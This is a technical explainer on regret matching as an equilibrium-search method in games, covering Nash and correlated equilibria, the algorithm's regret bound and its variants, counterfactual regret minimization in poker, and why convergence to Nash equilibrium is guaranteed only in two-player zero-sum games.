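# Regret matching as a search method in games that mix cooperation and competition, and why its guarantees stop at two-player zero-sum games

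## Games, equilibria and search before a move

Regret matching is a rule for learning which action to choose when the same decision comes up many times. After each round, a player calculates its regret for each action, which is how much more it would have earned so far by always taking that action. In the next round, it chooses an action at random, with probabilities proportional to the positive regrets. Game-playing programs can use this rule to search before a move. They simulate hundreds or thousands of rounds of the current position, using the rule to choose every player's actions, and base the move on the results.

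Libratus, a poker program that used methods from the same family as regret matching, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Gray, Lerer and colleagues used regret matching to build a program that ranked in the top 2% of human players on a popular Diplomacy website (*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, 2020). Theory explains the poker result far better than the Diplomacy one. Two poker players have exactly opposed interests, and in that setting the simulated strategies provably approach an equilibrium. Diplomacy has seven players who need one another's help, and there the same argument gives only a weaker guarantee.

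### Games as payoff tables

A game consists of players, a set of actions for each player, and a payoff for each player that depends on what everyone does. If there are two players and both choose at once, the game can be written as a table. Player 1 picks a row, player 2 picks a column, and the cell where they meet lists player 1's payoff followed by player 2's.

*Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a small variant of the game Matching Pennies. Each player secretly turns a coin to Heads or Tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and wins double if both show Tails.

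| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Tails** | 0, 0 | 2, −2 |

The numbers in every cell sum to zero, so one player's gain equals the other's loss. This is therefore a two-player zero-sum game, like chess or two-player poker.

In an identical-interest game, at the other extreme, all players receive the same payoff. For example, two colleagues in a city who cannot contact each other must each guess where to find the other. Both prefer meeting at the café to meeting at the station, but would rather meet at either place than miss each other.

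| | Café | Station |
|---|---|---|
| **Café** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Station** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Most real situations mix cooperation and competition. In an example from Kandasamy's *General Sum Games*, two friends want to spend the evening together, but player 1 would rather see a ballet and player 2 would rather hear a lecture.

| | Ballet | Lecture |
|---|---|---|
| **Ballet** | 10, 7 | 0, 0 |
| **Lecture** | 0, 0 | 7, 10 |

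A game is general-sum when its payoffs need not sum to zero, so players can gain or lose together. The label "zero-sum" can mislead when there are more than two players, because two of them can still gain together at the expense of a third. In Diplomacy, seven powers fight over a map of Europe for a fixed total payoff, yet cooperation is close to essential for winning.

A strategy is a player's way of choosing an action. A pure strategy always picks the same action, while a mixed strategy picks at random, using a set probability for each action. A best response is a strategy that earns the most, on average, against given strategies of the other players.

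### Nash equilibrium, and the distance from it

A Nash equilibrium is a set of independent strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one if players can randomize over their actions.

The coin game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players show Heads with probability 2/3. If player 2 plays this way, player 1 earns an average of 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 from Heads and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 from Tails. If player 1 plays this way, player 2 loses an average of 2/3 × 1 = 2/3 by showing Heads and 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 by showing Tails. Since both actions give the same average result, any mixture of them does too, and neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

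The second half of that check also shows that player 1 earns 2/3 a round on average whatever player 2 does. If player 1 instead always showed Tails to try for the double prize, player 2 could notice and always show Heads, leaving player 1 with nothing. Always showing Heads fails in the same way.

An equilibrium guarantees less in the other two games. The colleagues' game has three equilibria: both go to the café, both go to the station, or each goes to the café with probability 1/3 and earns 2/3 on average. Meeting at the station is an equilibrium even though both prefer the café, because neither gains by going to the café alone. The friends' game also has three equilibria. In two of them, the friends attend the same event, and the one who would have preferred the other event still earns 7. In the third, each picks their own favourite with probability 10/17, so they often miss each other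 and each earns only 70/17 on average, or about 4.1.

Programs seldom reach an exact equilibrium, so researchers measure how close they came. In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing only their own strategy. Exploitability also measures this kind of gap, using how much each player would gain by switching to a best response while the others' strategies stay fixed. Papers combine these gains in different ways. *Watermarked Game Solving via Perturbed Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) averages them over the players. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried, 2026) takes the largest gain and uses the sum as a separate measure.

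The difference matters even in the coin game. Suppose player 1 shows Heads half the time while player 2 keeps to 2/3. Player 1 still earns 2/3 a round and cannot gain by changing. Player 2 could gain 1/6 by always showing Heads, which would reduce the loss from 2/3 a round to 1/2. The exploitability is therefore 1/6 if summed over the players and 1/12 if averaged, but the strategies form a 1/6-Nash equilibrium under either convention. This is why an exploitability of ε guarantees only a 2ε-Nash equilibrium under the averaging convention, as Kim and Sandholm note.

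### Equilibria with a traffic light

In a Nash equilibrium, the players randomise separately. The two friends could do better by tossing one coin and going together to the ballet on heads or the lecture on tails. Each then earns 8.5 on average, and neither wants to deviate, since that would mean spending the evening alone.

A probability distribution over joint actions is a correlated equilibrium (CE) if no player can gain by departing from their assigned action after seeing it, provided the others follow theirs. Robert Aumann introduced the idea in 1974. *Learning (Coarse)-Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Games* (Barakat, 2025) illustrates it with two drivers at a traffic light. A driver who stops gets 0, and a driver who goes gets 1 if the other stops and −5 if the other also goes. The light shows green to one driver and red to the other, and each driver is equally likely to get green.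 A driver who sees green can infer that the other has red, so going earns 1 and stopping earns 0. A driver who sees red can infer that the other is going, so stopping earns 0 and going earns −5. Neither driver gains by departing from the signal. Independent strategies could not produce this distribution, because drivers who each sometimes go would sometimes go at the same time.

A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) is a weaker condition. Each player decides, before seeing any signal, whether to follow it or commit to one fixed action. Following the light earns 1/2 on average and always stopping earns 0. Always going earns 1 half the time and −5 the other half, which averages −2. (Barakat's notes mistakenly give 0.5 for always going, but the conclusion still holds.) Following the light earns the most, so the traffic light is also a CCE.

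A coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) can recommend an action that a player would do better to refuse, which a correlated equilibrium (CE) cannot. Roth's *Correlated Equilibria* (2017) gives an example in which two players have three actions, A, B and C, and identical payoffs. They get 1 each if both play A or both play B, −1 if one plays A and the other B, −1.1 if both play C, and 0 if only one of them plays C. Suppose a signal recommends A to both, B to both or C to both, each a third of the time. If both players follow it, each earns (1 + 1 − 1.1)/3 = 0.3 on average. A player who instead commits to A in advance, while the other follows the signal, earns (1 − 1 + 0)/3 = 0. Committing to B earns the same, and committing to C earns less than zero, so the signal is a CCE. It is not a CE, because a player who has just seen the recommendation C would do better to play A. Players who follow this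 CCE get the worst payoff in the game a third of the time, which helps show why a CCE can be too weak a target.

Every Nash equilibrium is a CE, because when players randomise independently, a player's own recommendation reveals nothing about the others' actions. Every CE is a CCE, because a player who cannot gain by deviating after seeing a recommendation cannot gain by deciding in advance to ignore it. Neither converse holds.

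A large practical advantage of the weaker notions is that a computer can quickly find a CE or a CCE by linear programming, given the payoff table. Finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete in general, even with two players if the game is not zero-sum, and researchers know no fast general method for PPAD-complete problems. A simple learning rule is therefore unlikely to find Nash equilibria quickly in all such games.

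### Searching before a move

Many real games are too big to write down as one table. Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has about 10^161 decision points, according to *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017). Programs therefore do much of their computing during play, on the current position. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) traces this practice, called search, to Turochamp, the chess engine that Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote in 1948. The same paper uses search to reach superhuman play in Fog of War chess, where each player sees only part of the board.

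The modern method starts from a blueprint, a policy for the whole game that developers compute or train in advance. The blueprint may be rough because it has to cover the whole game. At each turn, the program sets up a subgame, a smaller game that begins at the current position and looks only a little way ahead. Where the subgame stops, the program estimates the value of the rest of the game, typically with a neural network or by playing the blueprint forward. An equilibrium solver then computes strategies for all the players in the subgame, and the program plays its own strategy. In Gray and colleagues' Diplomacy program, the blueprint was trained on human games, the subgame covered a single turn with a shortlist of promising orders for each power, and the solver was regret matching.

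Search can matter more than the policy it starts from. *PokaiTrainer* (Yu, 2026) describes a program for the official doubles format of competitive Pokémon, where both players choose their moves simultaneously and each has on the order of a hundred options. The program treats every turn as a payoff table and solves it with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which applies regret matching separately at every decision point of a game with hidden information. With search, the program won 59% of 150 best-of-three matches against human players online. Without search, its trained policy lost even to a shallow search with a simple scoring rule.

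In chess, players take turns and nothing is hidden, so a program can score each legal move and play the highest. The coin game shows why that fails when players move at the same time. At equilibrium, Heads and Tails are both worth exactly 2/3 to player 1. A program with perfect estimates of both values would find them tied and could choose Heads every time, which would earn nothing against an opponent who noticed. To play well, the program needs the probabilities with which to mix Heads and Tails, and the values of the individual actions don't determine them.

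Hidden information causes the same problem. If player 2 turns the coin first but keeps it covered, the game is unchanged. Kubicek and colleagues use this version to show the danger of fixing an assumption about the opponent's past moves. If the program assumes that player 2 showed Heads with probability above 2/3, its best reply is always Heads. Below 2/3, it is always Tails. At exactly 2/3, every strategy looks equally good, including always Heads and always Tails, which an opponent can beat. One remedy enlarges the subgame by letting the opponent either play on or stop and collect a fixed payoff. In two-player zero-sum games, if that payoff equals what the opponent's best response would earn against the blueprint, the solution of the enlarged subgame is guaranteed to be no more exploitable than the blueprint.

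The value estimates at the far edge of the subgame need similar care. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) illustrates this with a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which the stakes double whenever someone plays Scissors. The equilibrium is 40% Rock, 40% Paper and 20% Scissors, and every action is worth 0 against it. A search that looks one move ahead therefore gets three zeros, from which it cannot recover the equilibrium probabilities. Those zeros are correct only if the opponent never adapts. The paper's method lets the opponent choose among several strategies for play beyond the edge of the subgame, so the solver has to find a strategy that is robust to those choices.

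In a solver based on regret matching, each simulated player tries only to reduce its own regret, not to reach an equilibrium directly. Its regret is how much more it would have earned over the run by always playing its best single action, with the others' play unchanged. Farina (2023) sets out two standard results in *Learning in games*. In a two-player zero-sum game, if every player's average regret per round shrinks to zero, the players' average strategies approach the set of Nash equilibria. In any finite game, under the same condition, the record of which actions were played together approaches the set of CCEs. Hartline (2026) shows in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* that a run of play leaves no player with regret exactly when that record is itself a CCE. The colleagues looking for each other, the friends with different tastes and the seven powers of Diplomacy are not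 playing two-player zero-sum games, so the Nash result does not cover them.

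## How regret matching updates a strategy

Both of those results require only that each simulated player's average regret per round shrink towards zero. Regret matching (RM) achieves this with one running total per action and simple arithmetic.

### The rule, and two rounds of rock-paper-scissors

A player with m actions keeps a cumulative regret R(a) for each action a. These totals start at 0, and each round has four steps.

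1. Take the positive part of each total, R⁺(a), which is R(a) if that is above 0 and otherwise 0.
2. Divide each R⁺(a) by the sum of them all. The results are the probabilities p(a) with which the player chooses its action this round.
3. After the round, find the payoff u(a) that each action earns against what the others did. Also find the strategy's average payoff v, which is the sum of p(a) × u(a) over the actions.
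4. Add u(a) − v, the round's regret for action a, to R(a).

If no total is positive, step 2 would divide by zero. This always happens in the first round. Later, it means the player has done at least as well as any fixed action would have. In this case, Gray and colleagues' program chooses uniformly at random, while the algorithm in *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) keeps the previous round's strategy. The guarantee below holds either way.

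In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Suppose the player starts with the uniform strategy, and the opponent plays paper and then rock.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy in round 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Payoffs against paper (average 0) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Cumulative regrets | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Strategy in round 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Payoffs against rock (average −1) | 0 | 1 | −1 |
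| Regrets from round 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Cumulative regrets | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Strategy in round 3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Only scissors has positive regret after the first round, so the player chooses it with certainty and loses to rock. Paper would have earned 2 more than scissors in that round, so the player shifts most of its probability to paper.

If the opponent plays scissors in round 3, all three regret totals come to 5/3 and the player returns to the uniform strategy. The opponent has now played each move once, so any fixed action would have earned 0 in total, while the player's average payoffs of 0, −1 and −2/3 add up to −5/3.

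### Why regret stays small

James Hannan proved in 1957 that a player can bring its average regret to zero or below in the long run, whatever the other players do. The mathematics behind regret matching comes from Blackwell's 1956 paper *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, which considers repeated games where a player receives a list of numbers each round instead of a single number. The player wants the running average of these lists to approach a target set. Blackwell's theorem gives the condition under which the player can force this against any opponent, and a procedure for doing so.

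Regret matching applies Blackwell's procedure to the list of a round's regrets, one per action, and the target is the set of lists with no positive entry. Farina (2021) derives the rule from these two choices in *Blackwell approachability and regret minimization on simplex domains*. The nearest point of the target to the running average is the same list with its positive entries replaced by 0, so the difference between the two is the average's positive part. The procedure calls for a strategy whose next list of regrets cannot move the average further in that direction, whatever the payoffs. Only the strategy that plays each action in proportion to its positive regret guarantees this.

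The name came much later, from Hart and Mas-Colell's *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium* (2000). Its main procedure leads to correlated equilibria and uses a finer kind of regret, which compares pairs of actions. The simpler rule that game-playing programs use appears in the discussion section, with a one-line remark that its proof is similar.

Regret matching spreads probability over every action with positive regret. Always choosing the action with the most regret is an older method called fictitious play. Hart and Mas-Colell (1999) point out in *A General Class of Adaptive Strategies* that fictitious play does not guarantee low regret. With two actions, an opponent who can predict the player's choice can give that action a payoff of 0 and the other a payoff of 1 in every round. After T rounds the player has a total of 0. The payoffs of the two actions add up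 to T, so playing one of them in every round would have earned at least T/2. An opponent facing regret matching may know the probabilities, but not which action the player will draw.

The proof that regret stays small takes three steps. Suppose first that the payoffs span a range of 1, so that no single-round regret exceeds 1 in absolute value.

The first step is to show that the strategy is orthogonal to the round's regrets. Let r(a) = u(a) − v be the round's regret for action a. The sum of p(a) × r(a) is 0 because v is the average of u(a) under the probabilities p(a). Since p(a) is proportional to R⁺(a), the sum of R⁺(a) × r(a) is also 0. In round 2 of the example, the positive parts were (0, 0, 1) and the regrets were (1, 2, 0), and the products of their matching entries sum to 0.

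Next, let L be the sum of the squares of the positive parts. If the player simply added r(a) to each R⁺(a), the new sum of squares would be

L + 2 × (sum of R⁺(a) × r(a)) + (sum of r(a)²).

The middle term is 0 by the first step. Each new positive part is at most |R⁺(a) + r(a)|, because R(a) is at most R⁺(a) and the rule sets negative results to 0. So L grows by at most the sum of r(a)², which is at most m.

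Finally, L starts at 0, so it is at most mT after T rounds. The player's regret is its largest cumulative regret. The square of that number, if it is positive, is one of the terms in L. Hence

regret after T rounds ≤ √(mT).

After T rounds with m actions, the average regret per round is at most √(m/T), which goes to zero as T grows. This bound holds however the other players choose. There can be any number of them, with opposed or shared interests, and they can know the rule and coordinate against it.

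If payoffs span a range Δ instead of 1, the bound becomes Δ√(mT), the form used in *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013). *No-Regret Learning and Game-Theoretic Equilibria* (Marks, 2008) gives a slightly tighter bound, with m − 1 in place of m. The tighter bound holds because the sum of squared regrets in a round is largest when v equals the lowest or highest payoff, and then at least one of the m regrets is 0.

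### How many rounds that takes

With 100 actions and a payoff range of 1, regret matching guarantees an average regret of at most 0.1 after 10,000 rounds. Lowering that bound to 0.01 takes a million rounds, because a tenfold reduction requires a hundred times as many.

Search during play can run far fewer rounds. Gray and colleagues ran between 256 and 4,096 rounds per turn in Diplomacy, where payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and an equal share is about 0.14. For a player with 20 candidate actions, the basic bound is 0.28 after 256 rounds and 0.07 after 4,096. The first guarantees almost nothing about the quality of the result, and the second is still half an equal share. Runs often do much better than this worst-case bound, but with so few rounds the bound explains little of how well they do.

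The dependence on T cannot improve in general. Hart and Mas-Colell observe that even if the other players just repeat fixed mixed strategies, random fluctuations in their play leave regrets of order 1/√T per round. Other rules can improve the dependence on m, however. Marks places regret matching in a family of rules that also contains Hedge, which gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with its regret. If the player chooses Hedge's step size well for the planned number of rounds, Marks's bound on its average regret is √(2 ln m / T). With 1,000 actions, Hedge needs about 1/72 as many rounds as regret matching for the same guarantee.

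Regret matching remains popular partly because it has no step size to choose. Multiplying every payoff by ten multiplies every total regret by ten and leaves the probabilities unchanged. This helps in search, where the stakes can differ a lot from one position to the next.

### Faster variants

*Solving Large Imperfect Information Games Using CFR+* (Tammelin, 2014) introduced the most influential change, RM+, which resets negative totals to 0 after every round instead of carrying them forward. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the totals after round 1 become (0, 0, 1) instead of (−1, 0, 1). The player still chooses scissors in round 2, and the same regrets of (1, 2, 0) then bring the totals to (1, 2, 1). The next strategy is 1/4 rock, 1/2 paper and 1/4 scissors, whereas plain regret matching still gives rock no weight.

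Resetting negative totals to 0 matters when a bad action becomes good. Suppose two actions have cumulative regrets of −100 and 100, and from now on the first has a payoff of 1 and the second 0. Under plain regret matching, the player keeps choosing the second action for 100 more rounds, until the first action's total rises to 0. Under RM+, the first action's total would already be 0, so it gets some probability after one round.

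The √(mT) bound also holds for RM+, with almost the same proof. Resetting can only raise a total, so the largest total is still at least as big as the true regret, and the sum of squares still grows by at most m per round. RM+ is usually much faster in practice, even though Anagnostides and colleagues note that neither rule's worst-case rate in two-player zero-sum games is better than 1/√T. They also prove a far larger gap between the two rules in games with shared interests.

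Other variants change how much each round counts. *Solving Imperfect-Information Games via Discounted Regret Minimization* (Brown and Sandholm, 2018) motivates this with a player who has three actions, worth 0, 1 and −1,000,000. The uniform strategy in round 1 earns about −333,333, so the first two actions each start with a cumulative regret of about 333,333. The player then chooses between them almost evenly. Because these initial regrets are so large and the two actions differ by only 1 per round, the player takes 471,407 rounds to settle on the better one.

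Linear RM gives round t a weight of t in the regrets and in the average strategy. This reduces the count in the example to 970 rounds and raises the theoretical bound by a factor of only 2/√3, or about 1.15. A program can get the same effect by multiplying the old totals by t/(t + 1) each round, which keeps the numbers small.

Discounted RM generalises this by shrinking positive regrets, negative regrets and old contributions to the average strategy at separate rates. Brown and Sandholm recommend multiplying positive totals by t^1.5/(t^1.5 + 1) and halving negative totals in each round t, so that negative regrets shrink quickly but are not erased at once. In their tests, combining linear weighting with the RM+ reset did worse than using either one alone, although the combination's theoretical bound is no worse than that of linear weighting.

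Optimistic RM counts the most recent round twice when it sets the next strategy, on the guess that the next round will resemble the last. The extra count isn't added to the stored totals. After the two rounds of rock-paper-scissors, the player would add the last round's regrets, (1, 2, 0), to the totals, (0, 2, 1), to get (1, 4, 1), and so play paper with probability 2/3 and rock and scissors with probability 1/6 each. Predictive RM is the general form, in which the player adds any forecast of the next round's regrets before taking the positive part. Optimistic RM uses the last round's regrets as the forecast.

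The last variant changes the order in which players update their strategies. With simultaneous updates, all players compute their regrets from the same set of strategies and then change together. With alternating updates, player 1 changes first, player 2 computes its regrets against player 1's new strategy, and so on through the remaining players. Brown and Sandholm report that alternating updates perform far better in practice. Alternation complicates the convergence theory, because the players' regrets no longer refer to the same sequence of strategy pairs.

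### Sampling the other players' actions

Step 3 of the rule can take a lot of computation. To find what each action earns against the others' mixed strategies, a program has to average over every combination of actions they might choose. With seven players and 20 actions each, there are 20^7, or 1.28 billion, combinations of all players' actions to evaluate in every round. In Diplomacy, evaluating each combination also requires simulating the next few turns.

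Sampled regret matching avoids this. Each player draws one action from its current strategy. For each player, the program then calculates what each of that player's actions would have earned against the actions the others drew, and updates the totals from those payoffs. That takes 7 × 20 = 140 evaluations. Gray and colleagues note that the number of evaluations per round generally grows with the sum of the players' action counts rather than their product.

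This still works because the proof above holds whatever the other players do, including drawing a single action. Each player's regret against the drawn actions therefore satisfies the √(mT) bound exactly. The difference between the drawn actions and the mixed strategies behind them is unbiased random noise, which over T rounds also adds up to order √T with high probability. So the average regret still goes to zero, with a somewhat larger constant in the bound.

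### From one decision to a whole hand of poker

So far, each player has made a single choice, at the same time as the others. A poker hand involves a series of choices, and a pure strategy for it must specify an action at every decision point the player might reach. Ten decision points with three actions each give 3^10 = 59,049 pure strategies, and each additional point triples the number. Regret matching over pure strategies would need a regret total for each one, which Gibson notes is infeasible even for games of moderate size.

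CFR, which Zinkevich, Johanson, Bowling and Piccione introduced in 2007, keeps one total per action at each decision point, so the same player needs only 30 totals. Each decision point is an information set, which is a set of situations that the player cannot tell apart. For example, holding a Queen and facing a bet is one decision point, whatever card the opponent holds.

The program runs a separate copy of regret matching at each decision point, using payoffs called counterfactual values. For each situation that belongs to the decision point, it takes the average payoff from there to the end of the game and multiplies it by the probability that chance and the other players would bring the game there. It then adds up the results. It leaves out the player's own probability of getting there, as if the player had steered towards that point on purpose, so it can still learn the value of a decision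 point that the player currently avoids.

Gibson's running example is Kuhn poker, which is small enough to work by hand. The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of two players puts in one chip and gets one card. Player 1 checks or bets one more chip, and player 2 can answer a bet by folding or calling. Suppose player 2 holds the Queen and faces a bet in the first iteration of CFR, when both players still choose their actions uniformly at random.

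Player 1 holds the King and player 2 the Queen in 1/6 of deals, and player 1 bets half the time, so that situation has weight 1/12. The same is true when player 1 holds the Jack. Folding loses one chip in both situations, for a counterfactual value of −1/6. Calling loses two chips to the King and wins two from the Jack, for a value of 0. The current even mix of calling and folding is worth −1/12, so calling has a regret of 1/12 and folding −1/12. Player 2 therefore always calls with the Queen in the next round. If player 1 then learns to bet less often with the Jack, the Jack's weight falls and calling's advantage over folding shrinks.

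It is not obvious that small regret at each point separately means small regret over the whole game. The link is an identity in Gibson's proofs. Take any alternative strategy for the whole game, and ask how much more it would have earned over the run. The answer is a sum over decision points. Each term is the alternative strategy's own probability of reaching the point, times the cumulative regrets there, averaged with the alternative's action probabilities. No probability exceeds 1, so the player's overall regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at its decision points. Applying the regret-matching bound to each gives

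average regret ≤ Δ × N × √m / √T,

where N is the number of the player's decision points and m is now the largest number of actions at any of them.

Kuhn poker uses a three-card deck, and each player has six decision points with two actions each and payoffs from −2 to 2. Even in this small game, the bound takes about 11.5 million rounds to fall to 0.01 chips. Brown and Sandholm say that the strongest versions of the method converge much faster in practice than their bounds, and otherwise the method would be too slow for real poker.

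CFR's average strategy at a decision point weights each round by the player's own probability of reaching that point in that round, so rounds in which the player would never have got there do not count. The bound assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they have seen and done. *No-Regret Learning in Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lanctot, Gibson and colleagues, 2012) extends a regret bound to some games where players do forget. This is useful because a program can save a lot of memory by discarding old information.

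According to *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021), CFR+ combines three of the changes described earlier: RM+ at each decision point, alternating updates, and an average strategy that weights round t by t. Regrets from all rounds keep equal weights. Tammelin found that CFR+ needed less than a tenth of plain CFR's rounds in one-card poker, even when plain CFR also alternated. Researchers then used CFR+ to essentially solve two-player limit Texas hold'em, and Libratus used it to solve the later parts of no-limit hands during play. Brown and Sandholm's discounted version, with the settings given above, beat CFR+ in every game they tried.

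## Why low regret gives a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games

A player who uses regret matching has little average regret after many rounds, whatever the other players do. If two players with exactly opposed interests both use it, a few lines of algebra show that their regret bounds together imply an approximate Nash equilibrium.

### The proof

Two players repeat a zero-sum game for T rounds, using the mixed strategies xₜ and yₜ in round t. Let x̄ and ȳ be their average strategies, so that x̄ gives each action its average probability over the T rounds. Let u₁(x, y) and u₂(x, y) be the players' expected payoffs. If each player's average regret is at most ε, then x̄ and ȳ form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

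Start with player 1's average regret, r₁. It equals the average payoff of the best fixed action minus P₁, the average payoff that player 1 actually received. A fixed action a would have earned the average of u₁(a, yₜ) over the run. A payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average over the opponent's actions, so this equals u₁(a, ȳ). The same reasoning works for player 2, which gives

r₁ = (highest u₁(a, ȳ) over actions a) − P₁

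r₂ = (highest u₂(x̄, b) over actions b) − P₂.

This step uses the fact that each player has only one opponent, whose average strategy determines what every fixed action would have earned. With two opponents, those earnings would also depend on which of the opponents' actions occurred together.

Next, suppose the players adopt x̄ and ȳ. Let g₁ be the most that player 1 could then gain by changing strategy alone. It is the same highest payoff minus u₁(x̄, ȳ), so

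g₁ = r₁ + P₁ − u₁(x̄, ȳ),

and likewise for player 2. Adding the two gives

g₁ + g₂ = r₁ + r₂ + (P₁ + P₂) − (u₁(x̄, ȳ) + u₂(x̄, ȳ)).

Because the game is zero-sum, the two players' payoffs cancel in every round of the run, so P₁ + P₂ is 0. Their payoffs from the average strategies also cancel, so the last bracket is 0. This leaves g₁ + g₂ = r₁ + r₂. Neither gain can be negative, so neither exceeds r₁ + r₂, which is at most 2ε.

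For example, suppose that in three rounds of the coin game the players show Heads and Heads, then Heads and Tails, then Tails and Heads. Player 1 earns 1, 0 and 0, an average of 1/3. Each player has shown Heads two times in three, so either fixed action would have earned player 1 an average of 2/3, and r₁ is 1/3. Player 2 lost an average of 1/3, while either fixed action would have lost 2/3, so r₂ is −1/3. The regrets add up to 0, and the average strategies are the exact equilibrium, although player 1's regret is large and no single round was close to equilibrium play. *Scale-Invariant Regret Matching and Online Learning with Optimal Convergence* (Zhang, Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2026) states the general fact that the exploitability of the average strategies, summed over the players, equals the sum of their average regrets.

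In the earlier example with 100 actions and 10,000 rounds, average regret is at most 0.1, so the average strategies form a 0.2-Nash equilibrium.

The result can also be stated without reference to learning. In a two-player zero-sum game, an ε-CCE is a distribution over pairs of actions from which neither player gains more than ε by committing in advance to one action. *A Proof that Coarse Correlated Equilibrium Implies Nash Equilibrium* (MacQueen, 2023) shows that if each player randomises independently using their own marginal of any such distribution, their strategies form a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

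### One value, and strategies that fit together

A two-player zero-sum game can have many equilibria, but they all give each player the same payoff. Suppose (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then u₁(x, y) is at least u₁(x′, y), because x is a best response to y. And u₁(x′, y) is at least u₁(x′, y′), because y′ minimizes player 1's payoff against x′. So the first equilibrium gives player 1 at least as much as the second. Swapping the two equilibria in this argument shows the reverse, so all three payoffs are equal. Player 1's equilibrium payoff, v, is called the value of the game, and player 2's is −v.

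The same chain shows that equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. Since u₁(x′, y) also equals v, x′ does as well against y as x does, and y holds x′ to the same payoff as y′ does. So (x′, y) is also an equilibrium, and players who choose their equilibrium strategies independently will still be playing an equilibrium.

Playing one's part of an equilibrium also guarantees the value v against an opponent who is not playing an equilibrium. An approximate solution guarantees slightly less: player 1's average strategy x̄ earns at least v − (r₁ + r₂) whatever player 2 does. This holds because player 1's best reply to ȳ earns at least v, and the proof shows that the worst-case payoff of x̄ is exactly r₁ + r₂ lower. A program can therefore run regret matching for both sides, keep only its own average strategy, and play it without predicting the opponent.

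Gibson tested three equilibrium strategies in Kuhn poker, which bet with a King never, half the time and always. Every pair tied at exactly 0 when averaged over both seats. Against an opponent who chose at random, the three won 111, 138 and 166 thousandths of a chip per game. A cruder strategy, which never called with a Jack, never folded a King and otherwise played at random, won 270 from the same opponent but lost to all three equilibrium strategies. An equilibrium strategy wins at least the game's value on average, but another strategy may win more from a weak opponent.

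### One number per position

Because the value is unique, a search can stop at a position and assign one number to each player, v and −v, regardless of which equilibrium the players would follow from there. It can then work backwards. Each position has a payoff table whose cells contain the immediate reward plus the value of the next position. Solving the table gives the position's value, which the search uses to compute an entry in the table one move earlier.

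If every cell of a table is wrong by at most d, then the expected payoff of every pair of strategies and the value of the table are also wrong by at most d. In games that discount future rewards by a factor γ below 1, an error at the edge of the search is multiplied by γ for each move between it and the root.

This scheme requires positions that both players can see in full. The search in Rock-Paper-Scissors with doubled stakes failed because it stopped after one player had chosen in secret. A search that stops only after both players have revealed their moves avoids the problem. With hidden cards, as in poker, a situation's value depends on what each player believes about the other's hand, so one number is not enough to describe it.

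*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) takes this approach. It adapts AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by combining a neural network with tree search, to games in which both players move at once. Each simulation starts at the current position. At every node, both players draw actions from their regret-matching strategies, with a small chance of choosing uniformly at random instead so that the search keeps trying every action. After a fixed number of moves, the simulation stops and a neural network estimates the value of the position reached. On the way back up, each node updates its regrets and passes its average payoff so far to the node above.

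Tree search in turn-taking games usually uses a different rule, which favours actions with high scores and adds a bonus for those rarely tried. Becker and Sunberg chose regret matching because existing convergence proofs for simultaneous moves require a rule whose average regret goes to zero at every node.

They also tried starting each node's regrets from the network's estimates instead of from zero. In a pursuit game between two car-like vehicles, with 50 simulations per decision, search with learned values beat unguided search by 0.60 points a game, averaged over both seats. Adding the learned regrets gained only 0.05 more in head-to-head play. In a game where one satellite tries to keep another in view, adding them gained 0.73, with a standard error of 0.30. The learned regrets helped only when they had very little weight in the search. Each experiment used a single trained model.

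### The average converges, but the current strategy may not

The proof applies to the average strategies x̄ and ȳ, not to the strategies in the final round, which can be very different. For example, when both players use plain regret matching on the coin game from a uniform start, they both show Heads with certainty in rounds 4 to 6. Player 2 loses 1 each time, and by round 7 has enough regret to show Tails with probability 4/5. In rounds 8 and 9, player 2 always shows Tails, while player 1 still has negative regret for Tails and keeps showing Heads. Player 1 doesn't switch mostly to Tails until round 10. The players' strategies keep cycling around the equilibrium, and only the averages converge to it.

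Running more rounds does not always fix this, even with improved versions of the rule. Cai, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergence Properties of Regret Matching Algorithms in Games*, ran several variants on the game below, where each entry is what the row player pays the column player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Centre** | 0 | 3 | −4 |
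| **Bottom** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the only equilibrium, the row player chooses Top, Centre and Bottom with probabilities 1/12, 1/12 and 5/6, and the column player chooses Left, Middle and Right with probabilities 1/3, 5/12 and 1/4. After 100,000 rounds, the current strategies of RM+, alternating RM+ and predictive RM+ still had a summed exploitability of around 0.1, but predictive RM+ with alternating updates converged quickly. Cai and colleagues also proved that RM+ converges in the last iterate if the game has a strict equilibrium, in which each strategy is the only best response to the other. Games that call for bluffing or mixing, such as poker and the coin game, generally have no strict equilibrium.

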